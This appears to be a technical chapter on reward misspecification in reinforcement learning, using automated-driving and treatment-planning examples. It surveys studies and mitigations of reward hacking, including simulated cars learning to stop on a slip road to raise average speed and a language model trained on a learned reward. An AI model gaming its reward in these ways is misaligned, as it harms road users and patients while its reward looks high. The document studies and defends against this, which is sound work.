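The middle step holds because no policy has a higher return than $\hat\pi$ under the inferred reward. Regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If every step earns between 0 and 1, this is only 2% of the highest possible return of 100, but it could come from two early steps that each earn 0 instead of 1. If training stops short of the best policy for the inferred reward, the bound increases by the trained policy's shortfall in inferred return.

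The bound is often far above the actual regret. In the commute example, where $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving out the school penalty is an error of 4 on one leg. This gives a bound of 80, but the actual regret was 1.89. The harmless shaping changed the reward on one leg by 20, which gives a bound of 400.

The more serious problem for a safety argument is that the premise covers every transition, while developers measure accuracy only on the data they have. Suppose a reward is wrong by 0.01 on 999 of every 1,000 transitions and by 5 on the remaining one. Its average error is about 0.015, so it looks accurate. But if a policy can reach that one kind of transition and keep repeating it, its inferred return at $\gamma = 0.99$ may be too high by 500. Training searches for policies with high inferred returns, so it will tend to find this one if it can.

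In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that a uniform limit on the error does not fit many realistic cases, because the reward used in training (the proxy) and the true reward can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They instead require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In traffic, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as training on such a proxy that produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

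### One wrong number and two routes

An invented example shows how an error in a single reward weight affects behaviour. A vehicle can take a short route (8 minutes, with a collision probability of 1 in 100,000) or a long route (10 minutes, with a collision probability of 1 in 1,000,000). The people concerned consider a collision as bad as 1,000,000 minutes of travel. The table gives the expected penalty for each route, in minutes, under the true weight and two inferred ones.

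| Weight of a collision | Short route | Long route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (true) | 18 | 11 | Long |
| 250,000 | 10.5 | 10.25 | Long |
| 100,000 | 9 | 10.1 | Short |

The choice flips at a weight of $2 / 0.000009$, or about 222,000, where the two extra minutes balance the extra risk. Understating the weight fourfold therefore causes no loss, but understating it fivefold causes the full loss of 7 minutes a trip. A developer who gradually lowered the weight and watched the vehicle would see no change until the flip.

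Such an error could easily come from the behavioural model. A driver who gives a collision its true weight but believes the risk is a tenth of its actual size will choose the same routes as a well-informed driver who gives a collision a weight of 100,000. A learning program that assumes the driver's beliefs are accurate will infer the lower weight.

Comparisons of individual trips might not reveal the error either. Any weight above 2 ranks the four possible outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: short without a collision, long without a collision, short with one, long with one. The wrong reward would therefore match every error-free label comparing two completed trips. It gives wrong rankings only when the choice is between a small probability of a collision and a certain delay. An assessor can test for this by asking people to compare risks instead of outcomes.

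The example also suggests a more useful limit on the loss than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The loss from choosing the wrong route cannot exceed the error in the weight multiplied by the difference in collision probability between the routes. For the weight of 100,000, this limit is $900{,}000 \times 0.000009 = 8.1$ minutes. The actual loss is 7 minutes, which is 8.1 less the 1.1 minutes by which the short route appeared better. In general, the loss is at most the sum, over all transitions, of the size of the reward error on each transition times the difference in how often the chosen policy and the best policy make that transition.

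### Flawed rewards under stronger optimisation

In the two-route example, the vehicle always finds the best route for its reward. Real training may not find the best policy, and a policy too weak to exploit an error in the reward can look safe. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as policies become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand for four simulators, trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, and scored the trained policies with a different reward that they treated as true. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

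| Simulator | Flaw in the training reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
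| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid, a video game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

A clear example is a motorway merge, where the policy controls autonomous cars joining from a slip road and simulated human drivers control the others. The true reward depends on commuting time, but the policy was trained to increase average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the autonomous cars on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the stopped cars made the average commute much longer.

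Other increases in a policy's capability can also lower the true reward. Rounding the cars' accelerations less coarsely left the training reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, more testing of the population gave the policy better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, the reward with too little weight on smooth movement did no damage as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained for more steps, the true reward rose and then fell. A "no" in the table therefore applies only to the kind of increase in capability they tested. If a vehicle manufacturer fits better sensors or lets the software steer more finely, earlier results with the same reward may no longer hold.

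The glucose case is less clear. A policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and is trained to minimise a medical measure of risk. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the patient's expected cost, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, and the larger networks did worse on that measure. An emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so these policies must have used more than that in extra insulin, on average, for each visit they prevented. Many patients and doctors would still prefer the lower risk. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) later used the same simulator with the roles reversed, treating cost as the flawed reward and a measure based on blood glucose as the true one. An assessor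 has to establish whose judgement defines the true reward before calling a treatment planner misaligned.

Positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not prevent these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it clearly positive in most cases, even for fully trained policies that had lost true reward. It was negative only in the merge case with average speed. The failures did not occur in pairs of rewards with very high correlation.

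The researchers chose the flaws and wrote every reward themselves, so the five failures in nine cases can't be used to estimate how often inferred rewards fail. Rewards learned from comparisons produced the same pattern in Tien and colleagues' robots, and Laidlaw and colleagues later found reward hacking in traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators and in a language model trained on a learned reward. The 2022 results do show that a small model's safety is poor evidence that a larger one will be safe. Four of the five declines came suddenly, so a developer who extrapolated from smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues proposed detecting such shifts by comparing each new policy with a trusted one.

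### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why this often happens in reinforcement learning. When it does, the true reward rises at first and then falls as training continues.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the frequencies. If each occupancy measure is a point in space, the achievable points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy's point as far as possible in that direction.

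Suppose, to simplify, that a vehicle's policies differ only in care, $x$, and speed, $y$, neither of which can be negative. A unit of care takes twice as much of the vehicle's limited time as a unit of speed, so $2x + y \le 3$. The true reward is $3x + y$, but the inferred reward is $x + y$, which gives care too little weight. Training starts at $x = y = 0.5$.

| Stage of training | Care | Speed | Inferred reward | True reward |
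|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Limit reached | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At first the policy has room to improve in both speed and care, so both rewards rise. Once it reaches the boundary, it can raise the inferred reward only by giving up care for speed, so the true reward falls. This happens even though the two rewards are only about 27 degrees apart, because the boundary deflects training in a direction that lowers the true reward. When training starts inside the solid, any two rewards less than 90 degrees apart rise together at first. They can diverge each time training meets a new face, and the risk increases as training goes on because each unit of movement adds less inferred reward.

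To estimate how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, cliffs, trees and random environments. They gave each a random true reward, then mixed it with another random reward to produce training rewards at various distances from the true one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The environments were small enough to solve by direct calculation and the study used no human data, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the problem would occur in a vehicle.

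The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Let $\theta$ be an upper limit on the angle between the inferred and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as the next step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat R \rVert$$

where $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi_i$ and $\lVert \hat R \rVert$ is the length of the inferred reward after removing the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The left side is the gain in inferred reward for each unit of change in behaviour. When that gain is too small, some reward within the permitted angle would fall if training continued.

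In the example, the gain is 1.41 on the way to the limit and 0.45 along it. With $\theta$ at 27 degrees, the right side is 0.63, so training stops at the limit with a true reward of 4. The highest achievable true reward is 4.5, with all effort on care. If the developers had known that the angle was below about 18 degrees, which corresponds to a STARC distance of about 0.16, they could safely have continued, because no reward that close to the inferred one would decrease along the limit.

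Early stopping prevented every decline in true reward in the tests, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. The losses were smaller when the two rewards were closer. The rule is designed to prevent a decline under every reward within the angle, so it often stops training while the true reward is still rising. Stopping early also leaves the policy closer to its random starting point, so a half-trained driving policy may be dangerous even if it has not yet begun to exploit its reward.

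The guarantee depends entirely on $\theta$. If $\theta$ is too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule, whereas too large a value only makes training stop sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or by having experts judge outcomes directly. Expert judgement looks safer, because Skalse and Abate's results on wrong discount factors show that even a nearly correct behavioural model may not usefully limit the angle.

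### Training methods that allow for a wrong reward

Developers can penalise policies that stray from behaviour they trust, rather than stop training early. Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each situation, and not only by the actions they choose. One different turn at a junction is a small change in actions, but it can put the vehicle on an unfamiliar road for the rest of the journey. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, which is 0 when two policies visit the same situations equally often and infinite when the new policy visits a situation that the trusted one never does. In their four realistic settings, penalising differences in occupancy prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on differences in actions.

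In 2026, Liu and colleagues extended this approach by training against a whole set of rewards. The set contains every reward that has correlation $r$ with the inferred one over the trusted policy's behaviour, and training looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable member. If both rewards are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, and $g$ is the new policy's average inferred reward, then the true improvement over the trusted policy is at least

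$$r\,g \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Suppose $r = 0.7$ and the gain in inferred reward is $g = 1$. A policy with a $\chi^2$ of 1.5 has a guaranteed improvement of about 0.2. With a $\chi^2$ of 3, the formula gives about $-0.3$, so the same gain in inferred reward doesn't guarantee any improvement.

This guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the new policy visits nothing that the trusted one never visits. Nothing limits how bad the true reward could be in those unvisited places. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose, because those values produced the policies with the best worst-case return. This search cannot show that the real correlation is that high.

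The two-route vehicle shows how much the method depends on $r$. Suppose the trusted policy takes each route half the time, and the inferred weight is 100,000. The correlation between inferred and true rewards is then above 0.99999, because the rare collisions dominate both. With the exact correlation, the formula still gives the true loss of 3.5 minutes a trip for always taking the short route, so the method rejects that policy. Always taking the long route would save 3.5 minutes a trip, but the method rejects that policy too, because its inferred reward is lower than the trusted policy's, so the vehicle does no better or worse than before.

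However, a robust method gives no protection against a rare disaster missing from the data used to set it up. In practice, someone has to estimate the correlation from records, and ten thousand trips would contain no collision about 95% of the time. When they contain none, both costs equal travel time, so their correlation is exactly 1, the penalty disappears, and the method chooses the short route.

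In Liu and colleagues' five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty and were competitive on the true reward. But the worst-case scores excluded any trajectory that visited situations the trusted policy had never encountered. Liu and colleagues reported the share of such visits separately, and that share may matter more for safety than the score. Part of the improvement also came from better estimates of where the new policy went. When Liu and colleagues more thoroughly trained the network that makes these estimates, policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also entered unfamiliar situations less often.

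A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway. This excludes implausible rewards and shows under which weights the policy would do worst. The variant lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on a feature that the developers had not listed, so its users need to be confident that they have listed every feature that matters.

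*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method that screens individual transitions during training. The agent learns from a store of past transitions. When a new transition has a reward that differs from what the agent predicted, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it. It then scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the transition if including it lowers the score.

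In one test, an agent earns reward for moving a box upwards, but pressing a certain cell gives a false bonus of 5. The quickest way to keep collecting the bonus moves the box down. A policy that chases the bonus scores badly by the standards the agent learned before it encountered the bonus, so the program rejects the transitions that would teach that policy.

If the agent's current estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for both policies, the method never accepts a transition that makes the forecast policy worse by more than $2\varepsilon$. As in the basic regret bound, this is because each of the two estimates can be off by up to $\varepsilon$. The limit applies to each transition separately, so it does not rule out a gradual decline over many of them.

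Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It needs initial data that contain no exploitation of the faulty reward. Without such data it did no better than ordinary training, though 300 steps of preliminary training were enough in the box task. Simply freezing the reward estimate after preliminary training also matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the clean data. But performance fell sharply where the frozen estimate contained errors. On the robot tasks, the full method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

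Opryshko and colleagues also tested whether a penalty for straying from a trusted policy could have achieved the same result in the grid worlds. They looked for a penalty strength that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the trusted policy and the one that exploits the false reward. In one grid world no such strength existed in any of ten runs, and in the box task it existed in at most six. The comparison used finished policies and did not train any with the penalty, but it shows that a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploitation can also suppress the improvement.

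The main weakness of screening transitions for corrupted inference is that it misses errors present from the start. If the reward has always given a collision a weight of 100,000, the agent's estimates will contain the same mistake, and every transition that favours the short route will look like an improvement. The method is better suited to a sensor that fails in a new situation, or to tampering that begins after the clean data are collected.

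Two other proposals try to identify which parts of a reward to trust. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to reward signals that are more uncertain. That can help only if the wrong signals are also the uncertain ones, and a weight inferred from thousands of drivers who share a mistaken belief would be wrong but have little uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns language models, reduces the influence of an action if a small change in the reward could reverse its apparent advantage. In a toy test, a single overall penalty only partly prevented hacking and was too cautious, while weighting each action separately gave the highest true reward. The method requires a realistic limit on how wrong the reward may be, as early stopping does.

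Developers can also keep the disputed weight out of training. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues for training systems to predict outcomes and applying preferences afterwards when objectives may change. A vehicle that estimated travel time and collision risk separately could adopt a corrected weight without retraining, but the weight would still have to be right.

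### When conditions change after deployment

An inferred reward can be accurate enough for the roads or patients it was developed on and still fail elsewhere. The simplest reason is that new conditions can let the policy accumulate the same reward error for longer. Suppose a reward is too high by 0.01 for every second that a car stands still. Ignoring discounting, this error adds 0.1 to the total reward for a ten-second stop and 36 for an hour-long stop.

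A harmless error can also become harmful when conditions change. With an inferred weight of 250,000, the vehicle in the two-route example correctly chose the long route. Suppose that on an icy day both collision probabilities rise tenfold and a diversion lengthens the long route to 31 minutes. The inferred costs are now 33 minutes for the short route and 33.5 for the long one, so a vehicle that recalculates its route takes the short one. The true costs are 108 and 41 minutes. The error therefore adds 67 minutes to the true cost of each trip, close to the limit of $750{,}000 \times 0.00009 = 67.5$.

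A vehicle that was trained in good weather with a weight of 100,000 and doesn't recalculate would keep to the short route on ice. If the long route still took 10 minutes, a vehicle that recalculated with the same weight would switch to it. An assessor should therefore find out whether a system plans again when conditions change or applies a fixed policy, since the same reward error can have opposite effects.

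Potential shaping can also become harmful when the environment changes, because an inferred reward may attach the bonus for entering a state to the action that used to lead there. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) explains that such a reward is tied to the original transitions and may not match those of a new environment. In the commute, the shaped reward for turning towards the school was 17. If roadworks now send every car that makes this turn back to where it started, the vehicle can collect 17 every time it turns. At $\gamma = 0.9$, driving in circles forever has an inferred return of 170, compared with 5.39 for the ring road, but a true return of $-10$.

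Skalse and Abate prove that when demonstrations leave an ambiguity like that of the clear and jammed road, and the transition probabilities then change, however slightly, the rewards that fit the demonstrations can be as far apart in the new environment as the STARC distance allows. A similar result holds when a system uses an inferred reward with a different discount factor from the one under which it was learned. These are worst cases, but similarity between the old and new environments does not rule them out.

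Demonstrations from several environments can remove much of this ambiguity. If a road is jammed 50% of the time, we can infer from drivers' behaviour only that the average reward is $-2$. If drivers with the same preferences also use a road that is jammed 90% of the time, we can infer from their behaviour there that the average is $-2.8$. Together the two averages determine the rewards, $-1$ for a clear road and $-3$ for a jammed one. However, the environments have to differ enough. With these two roads, an error of 0.01 in the second average changes the estimated gap between the two rewards by only 0.025. If the second road were jammed 51% of the time, the same error would change the gap by 1.

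*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a reward as transferable, within some tolerance, if the best policy for it remains nearly optimal under the true reward for every set of transition probabilities on a stated list. The theory assumes that all the experts share one true reward and act nearly optimally in different environments, and it adds an error term if they do not. Because expert demonstrations are expensive, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which environments to collect them in. Their method first samples all the available environments in turn, then picks those that most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations in their experiments, and its guarantee covers new transition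 probabilities.

For a vehicle, this means recording drivers in snow, heavy traffic and unfamiliar road layouts, rather than more of the same commute. For a treatment planner, it could mean using records from hospitals whose patients respond differently to the same drugs. But the doctors at those hospitals must have the same goals. If one hospital prescribes less of a drug because of its cost, the program may treat a difference in budgets as evidence of what all the doctors want.

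## Converting lost expected reward into expected harm

In the two-route example, the learning program gave a collision a tenth of its true weight, so the vehicle took the short route and lost the equivalent of 7 minutes of expected true reward per trip. The short route saves two minutes per trip but raises collisions from 1 to 10 per million trips. Suppose a different fault makes the vehicle drive slowly on the long route, so that the trip takes 17 minutes and the collision risk stays at one in a million. Counting that risk as one minute, the expected total is $17 + 1 = 18$ minutes, the same as on the short route. The two faulty policies have equal regret, but only the first causes extra collisions, nine per million trips.

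### Why a percentage loss is not a measure of harm

Expressing the loss as a percentage doesn't help, because a reward has no natural zero. Counting only penalties, the short route is 64% worse than the long one (18 against 11). Adding a reward for arriving shrinks that percentage without changing any choice or preventing any collision. With a reward of 100, the totals become 82 and 89, and the loss is 8%. With a reward of 1,000, the loss is 0.7%.

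Skalse and Abate divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies. This removes the effect of such bonuses, but makes the result depend on how bad the worst policy is. If the two routes are the only options, the loss is 100% of the gap. If there is also a reckless policy that takes 8 minutes and crashes once in a thousand trips, for an expected penalty of 1,008, the same loss is only 0.7% of the gap.

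A system with zero regret can still cause harm. The long route is the best available, yet it causes one collision per million trips. A buyer also needs to know what would happen without the system, for example if people kept driving.

Expected reward also combines harms of different severity, to different people and at different times, into one number. Many slight injuries can add up to the same number as one death, and saving passengers two minutes can offset injuries to pedestrians. Discounting gives later harm less weight. If a vehicle makes ten decisions a second with $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 50 seconds ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one.

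### From reward terms to injuries

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of outcomes. Let $w_k$ be the cost of one unit of outcome $k$, and $f_k(\pi)$ the average amount of that outcome per trip under policy $\pi$. Without discounting, the regret of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) = \sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k(\hat\pi) - f_k(\pi^*)\big]$$

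For the short route this is $1 \times (8 - 10) + 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000009 = -2 + 9 = 7$, and for the slow policy it is $1 \times (17 - 10) + 0 = 7$. Adding the terms hides the difference between the two, so an assessor who wants to know the harm should keep the outcomes separate. The expected change in outcome $k$ over $N$ trips is $N\,[f_k(\hat\pi) - f_k(\pi^*)]$, measured in collisions or injuries instead of units of reward.

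The assessor first lists hazards without looking at the reward, because the reward may omit some of them. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists hazards for an automated vehicle, including collisions, harm to passengers from hard braking, moving doors, electric shock and fire, and medical emergencies or assaults on board. The assessor then maps each term of the reward to the outcomes it affects. For instance, a comfort term may be the only one that discourages braking hard enough to throw a standing passenger to the floor. A hazard that no term covers stays on the list because the policy was not trained to avoid it.

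Next the assessor estimates how often each outcome occurs under the trained policy and under an alternative. The alternative should be the best policy when the aim is to measure the damage done by the reward error, and present-day human driving when the aim is to decide whether to deploy. The expected harm is the difference in frequency multiplied by the exposure, which is the number of trips on which the error changes what the vehicle does. If a fleet makes 25 million trips a year but only 10 million offer both routes, the exposure is 10 million trips a year.

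Johansson and Sanfridson argue for grouping results into consequence classes, each with its own frequency limit. They consider the usual hazard analysis for road vehicles, from the ISO 26262 standard, unsuitable for automated driving, partly because the vehicle's own decisions change how often it encounters hazards. An inferred reward also changes this exposure because it determines which road the vehicle takes, so an assessor who varies the reward but holds exposure fixed will miss the resulting harm.

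The table below completes the procedure for 10 million trips a year, using an invented split between classes. It counts collisions by their most serious result, and the last two columns show whether the worst-injured person was inside or outside the vehicle.

| Most serious result | Long route | Short route | Extra, inside | Extra, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 6 | 50 | – | – |
| Minor injury | 3 | 39 | 7 | 29 |
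| Serious injury | 0.9 | 10 | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| Death | 0.1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

The passengers save a total of 20 million minutes a year, while people outside the vehicle suffer 84% of the extra injury collisions. Under the slow policy, the passengers would lose 70 million minutes but the policy would cause no extra injuries, so someone choosing between the two faults would be unlikely to consider them equal.

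This kind of shift can happen without changing the total number of deaths. *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from the Japanese traffic research association IATSS, compares two imaginary manufacturers whose vehicles are each involved in 94 deaths. The first has 10 deaths inside its vehicles and 84 outside, and the second has 1 inside and 93 outside. Many buyers might prefer the second, though the first is arguably fairer to people who never chose to ride. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires that protecting people outside the vehicle not come second to protecting those inside. A system acting on a reward inferred only from passengers' ratings could easily break that rule, and only a report that counts deaths inside and outside the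 vehicle separately would show it.

### Conditional value at risk

A mean can also hide how bad the worst trips are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $F_C^{-1}(v)$ is the cost at or below which a fraction $v$ of trips fall, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(v)\,dv$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. Here are two invented policies with the same mean cost of 12 minutes:

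| Outcome | Cost in minutes | Cautious policy | Assertive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 10 | 90% | 97% |
| Long delay | 30 | 10% | 2% |
| Passenger hurt by hard braking | 170 | 0% | 1% |

The worst 5% of the cautious policy's trips are all long delays, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 30. The worst 5% of the assertive policy's trips are the injuries, the delays and enough ordinary trips to make up the 5%, so its CVaR is $(0.01 \times 170 + 0.02 \times 30 + 0.02 \times 10)/0.05 = 50$. The two policies have the same mean, but the assertive policy's higher CVaR shows that it has a worse tail.

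It also separates the two faulty policies from the start of this section, provided the assessor knows the collision probabilities and chooses $\alpha$ sensibly.

| Policy | Mean cost | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 11 | 30 | 1,000,010 |
| Short route | 18 | 208 | 1,000,008 |
| Slow policy | 18 | 37 | 1,000,017 |

In the last column, the worst millionth of trips consists entirely of collisions under all three policies. CVaR then no longer depends on how frequent collisions are, and the short route scores best because its crashes happen on shorter journeys. Averaging over a smaller fraction of the worst trips is therefore not always more cautious.

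At $\alpha = 0.05$, all the collisions fall within the worst 5% of trips, so the effect is the same as multiplying the weight of a collision by 20. A vehicle trained to minimise this CVaR would choose the long route even with the faulty weight of 100,000, because the long route has a CVaR of 12 and the other route has 28. This gives a useful margin against an underestimated weight, but no protection if the inferred reward leaves collisions out, since the weight being multiplied is then zero.

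The harder problem is estimating the CVaR. About 90% of samples of 10,000 recorded trips on the short route contain no collision, and the estimate is then 8, lower than the 10 of a collision-free long route. If a sample contains one collision, the estimate jumps to 2,008. The correct value is 208, which no sample of that size can produce. For events this rare, an assessor learns more from a separate estimate of their frequency, with its margin of error, than from any summary of the recorded costs.

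### Inferring a distribution of rewards

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a single reward for each action in each state. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) instead infer a probability distribution over rewards, which can represent an action that usually brings a moderate reward but occasionally a heavy penalty. This distribution describes how the reward varies from one occasion to the next, whereas the distribution in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually describes uncertainty about one fixed reward.

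Earlier methods look for a reward under which the expert does at least as well as the learner on average. Wu and colleagues require more. One distribution of returns dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to fall below that threshold. The method measures how far the expert falls short of dominating the learner by

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[F_E(z) - F_\pi(z)\big]_+\,dz$$

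where $F_E(z)$ and $F_\pi(z)$ are the probabilities that the expert's and the learner's returns are at most $z$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the expert drives like the cautious policy in the table and the learner like the assertive one. Their means match exactly, so a method that compares means finds nothing to correct. The integral is 1.4, because the expert has more delayed trips than the learner has delays and injuries together (10% against 3%, over a range of 20 minutes).

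In each training cycle, the program samples random rewards to compute returns for the expert and the current policy, updates its estimate of the policy's return distribution, and improves the policy on a chosen risk measure, usually CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. It then adjusts the reward distribution to reduce the shortfall in dominance while keeping that distribution close to a prior.

A simulated risk-averse agent in a small grid world could walk to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied widely. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. From those ten paths, the method recovered both goals and the variability of the second. A Bayesian method did not recover the variability and wrongly inferred a high reward in an empty corner. In recordings of freely moving mice, the average rewards inferred from behaviour had a correlation of around 0.3 with measured dopamine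 levels.

The largest tests used simulated running and hopping robots. Whenever a robot moved too fast or leaned too far, it had a 10% chance of a large penalty. Each method learned from ten demonstrations by an expert trained to avoid bad outcomes. In the table, behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward, and ValueDICE is a conventional method based on average returns.

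| Task | Expert | Distributional method | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,540 | 3,469 | 2,828 | 1,259 |
| Hopper | 892 | 886 | 346 | 260 |
| Walker2d | 1,478 | 1,526 | 1,321 | 798 |

In a further HalfCheetah test, Wu and colleagues replaced the dominance measure with a comparison of means and changed nothing else. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the worst variant and 1 is the best. So comparing whole distributions seems to account for much of the gain.

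These are overall scores, though, and do not show how often each robot incurred the penalty. The simulated experts had also learned with a CVaR objective, the kind of risk measure the method assumes. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of measure mattered little as long as it stayed fairly close to the expert's real attitude to risk, but nobody knows a human driver's attitude in advance. A driver who avoids a road may think it slow on average or may fear a rare accident there, and the assumed risk measure and the prior largely determine which explanation the program infers. Wu and colleagues suggest heavy-tailed priors when rare events dominate the return, but the robot tests used a standard normal prior, and a penalty with a 10% chance is far more frequent than one collision in 100,000 trips.

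*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) covers an easier case, in which the reward is known and the policy only has to reproduce the expert's distribution of returns. That may be enough for a developer who trusts the reward and has careful demonstrators.

### Would a correct reward make this unnecessary?

If the true reward is right, it already accounts for how bad harm is. The people concerned said that a collision is as bad as a million minutes of travel, which implies that they are indifferent between the short route and the slow policy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility. If the reward is that utility, minimising CVaR counts the dislike of risk twice and makes passengers wait longer than they think worthwhile.

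The argument is sound, but a deployed system rarely meets its conditions. The reward has to contain every attribute that matters, and HORIBA MIRA's list includes many hazards that a sum of minutes and collisions leaves out. The people concerned also have to agree on the weights. Suppose half of them value a collision at 200,000 minutes and the other half at 1,800,000. The average is the million in the example, yet the first group would prefer the short route (10 minutes against 10.2) and the second would strongly prefer the long one (11.8 against 26). Using only the average weight hides this disagreement.

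Even when the reward's weights are correct, the expected reward will be wrong if the probabilities are wrong. If the developers believe that the short route has one collision in 500,000 trips, when the real figure is one in 100,000, they will set its expected penalty too low, at 10, and choose that route.

Some duties are fixed limits that a system must not trade for expected reward. Under the Commission's 2022 regulation, when a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics, even if doing so would increase expected reward. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), requires automated valet parking to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in the vehicle's path, and saving time does not justify an exception. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving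 Systems* derives limits of this kind on the vehicle's driving decisions from quantitative criteria for acceptable risk. Expected reward is still a good way to choose among the policies that respect the limits.

### How much risk is acceptable

One option is to set an absolute limit. The Commission's 2022 regulation gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure for bringing automated vehicles to market, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. If one collision in 100 is fatal, as in the table of injuries above, the short route causes $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, which is above this limit, and the long route causes $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which is below it. If only one collision in 1,000 were fatal, the short route would also be below the limit, even though nine out of ten of its collisions are avoidable. Meeting an absolute limit therefore does not prove that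 the reward is right.

The unit of risk also affects which policy looks safer. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough* also gives the probability of death or serious injury per hour of driving as an example measure of the remaining risk. By that measure the slow policy looks safer than the long route, at $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour, only because it spreads the same number of collisions over more hours. Risk per trip or per kilometre doesn't have this flaw.

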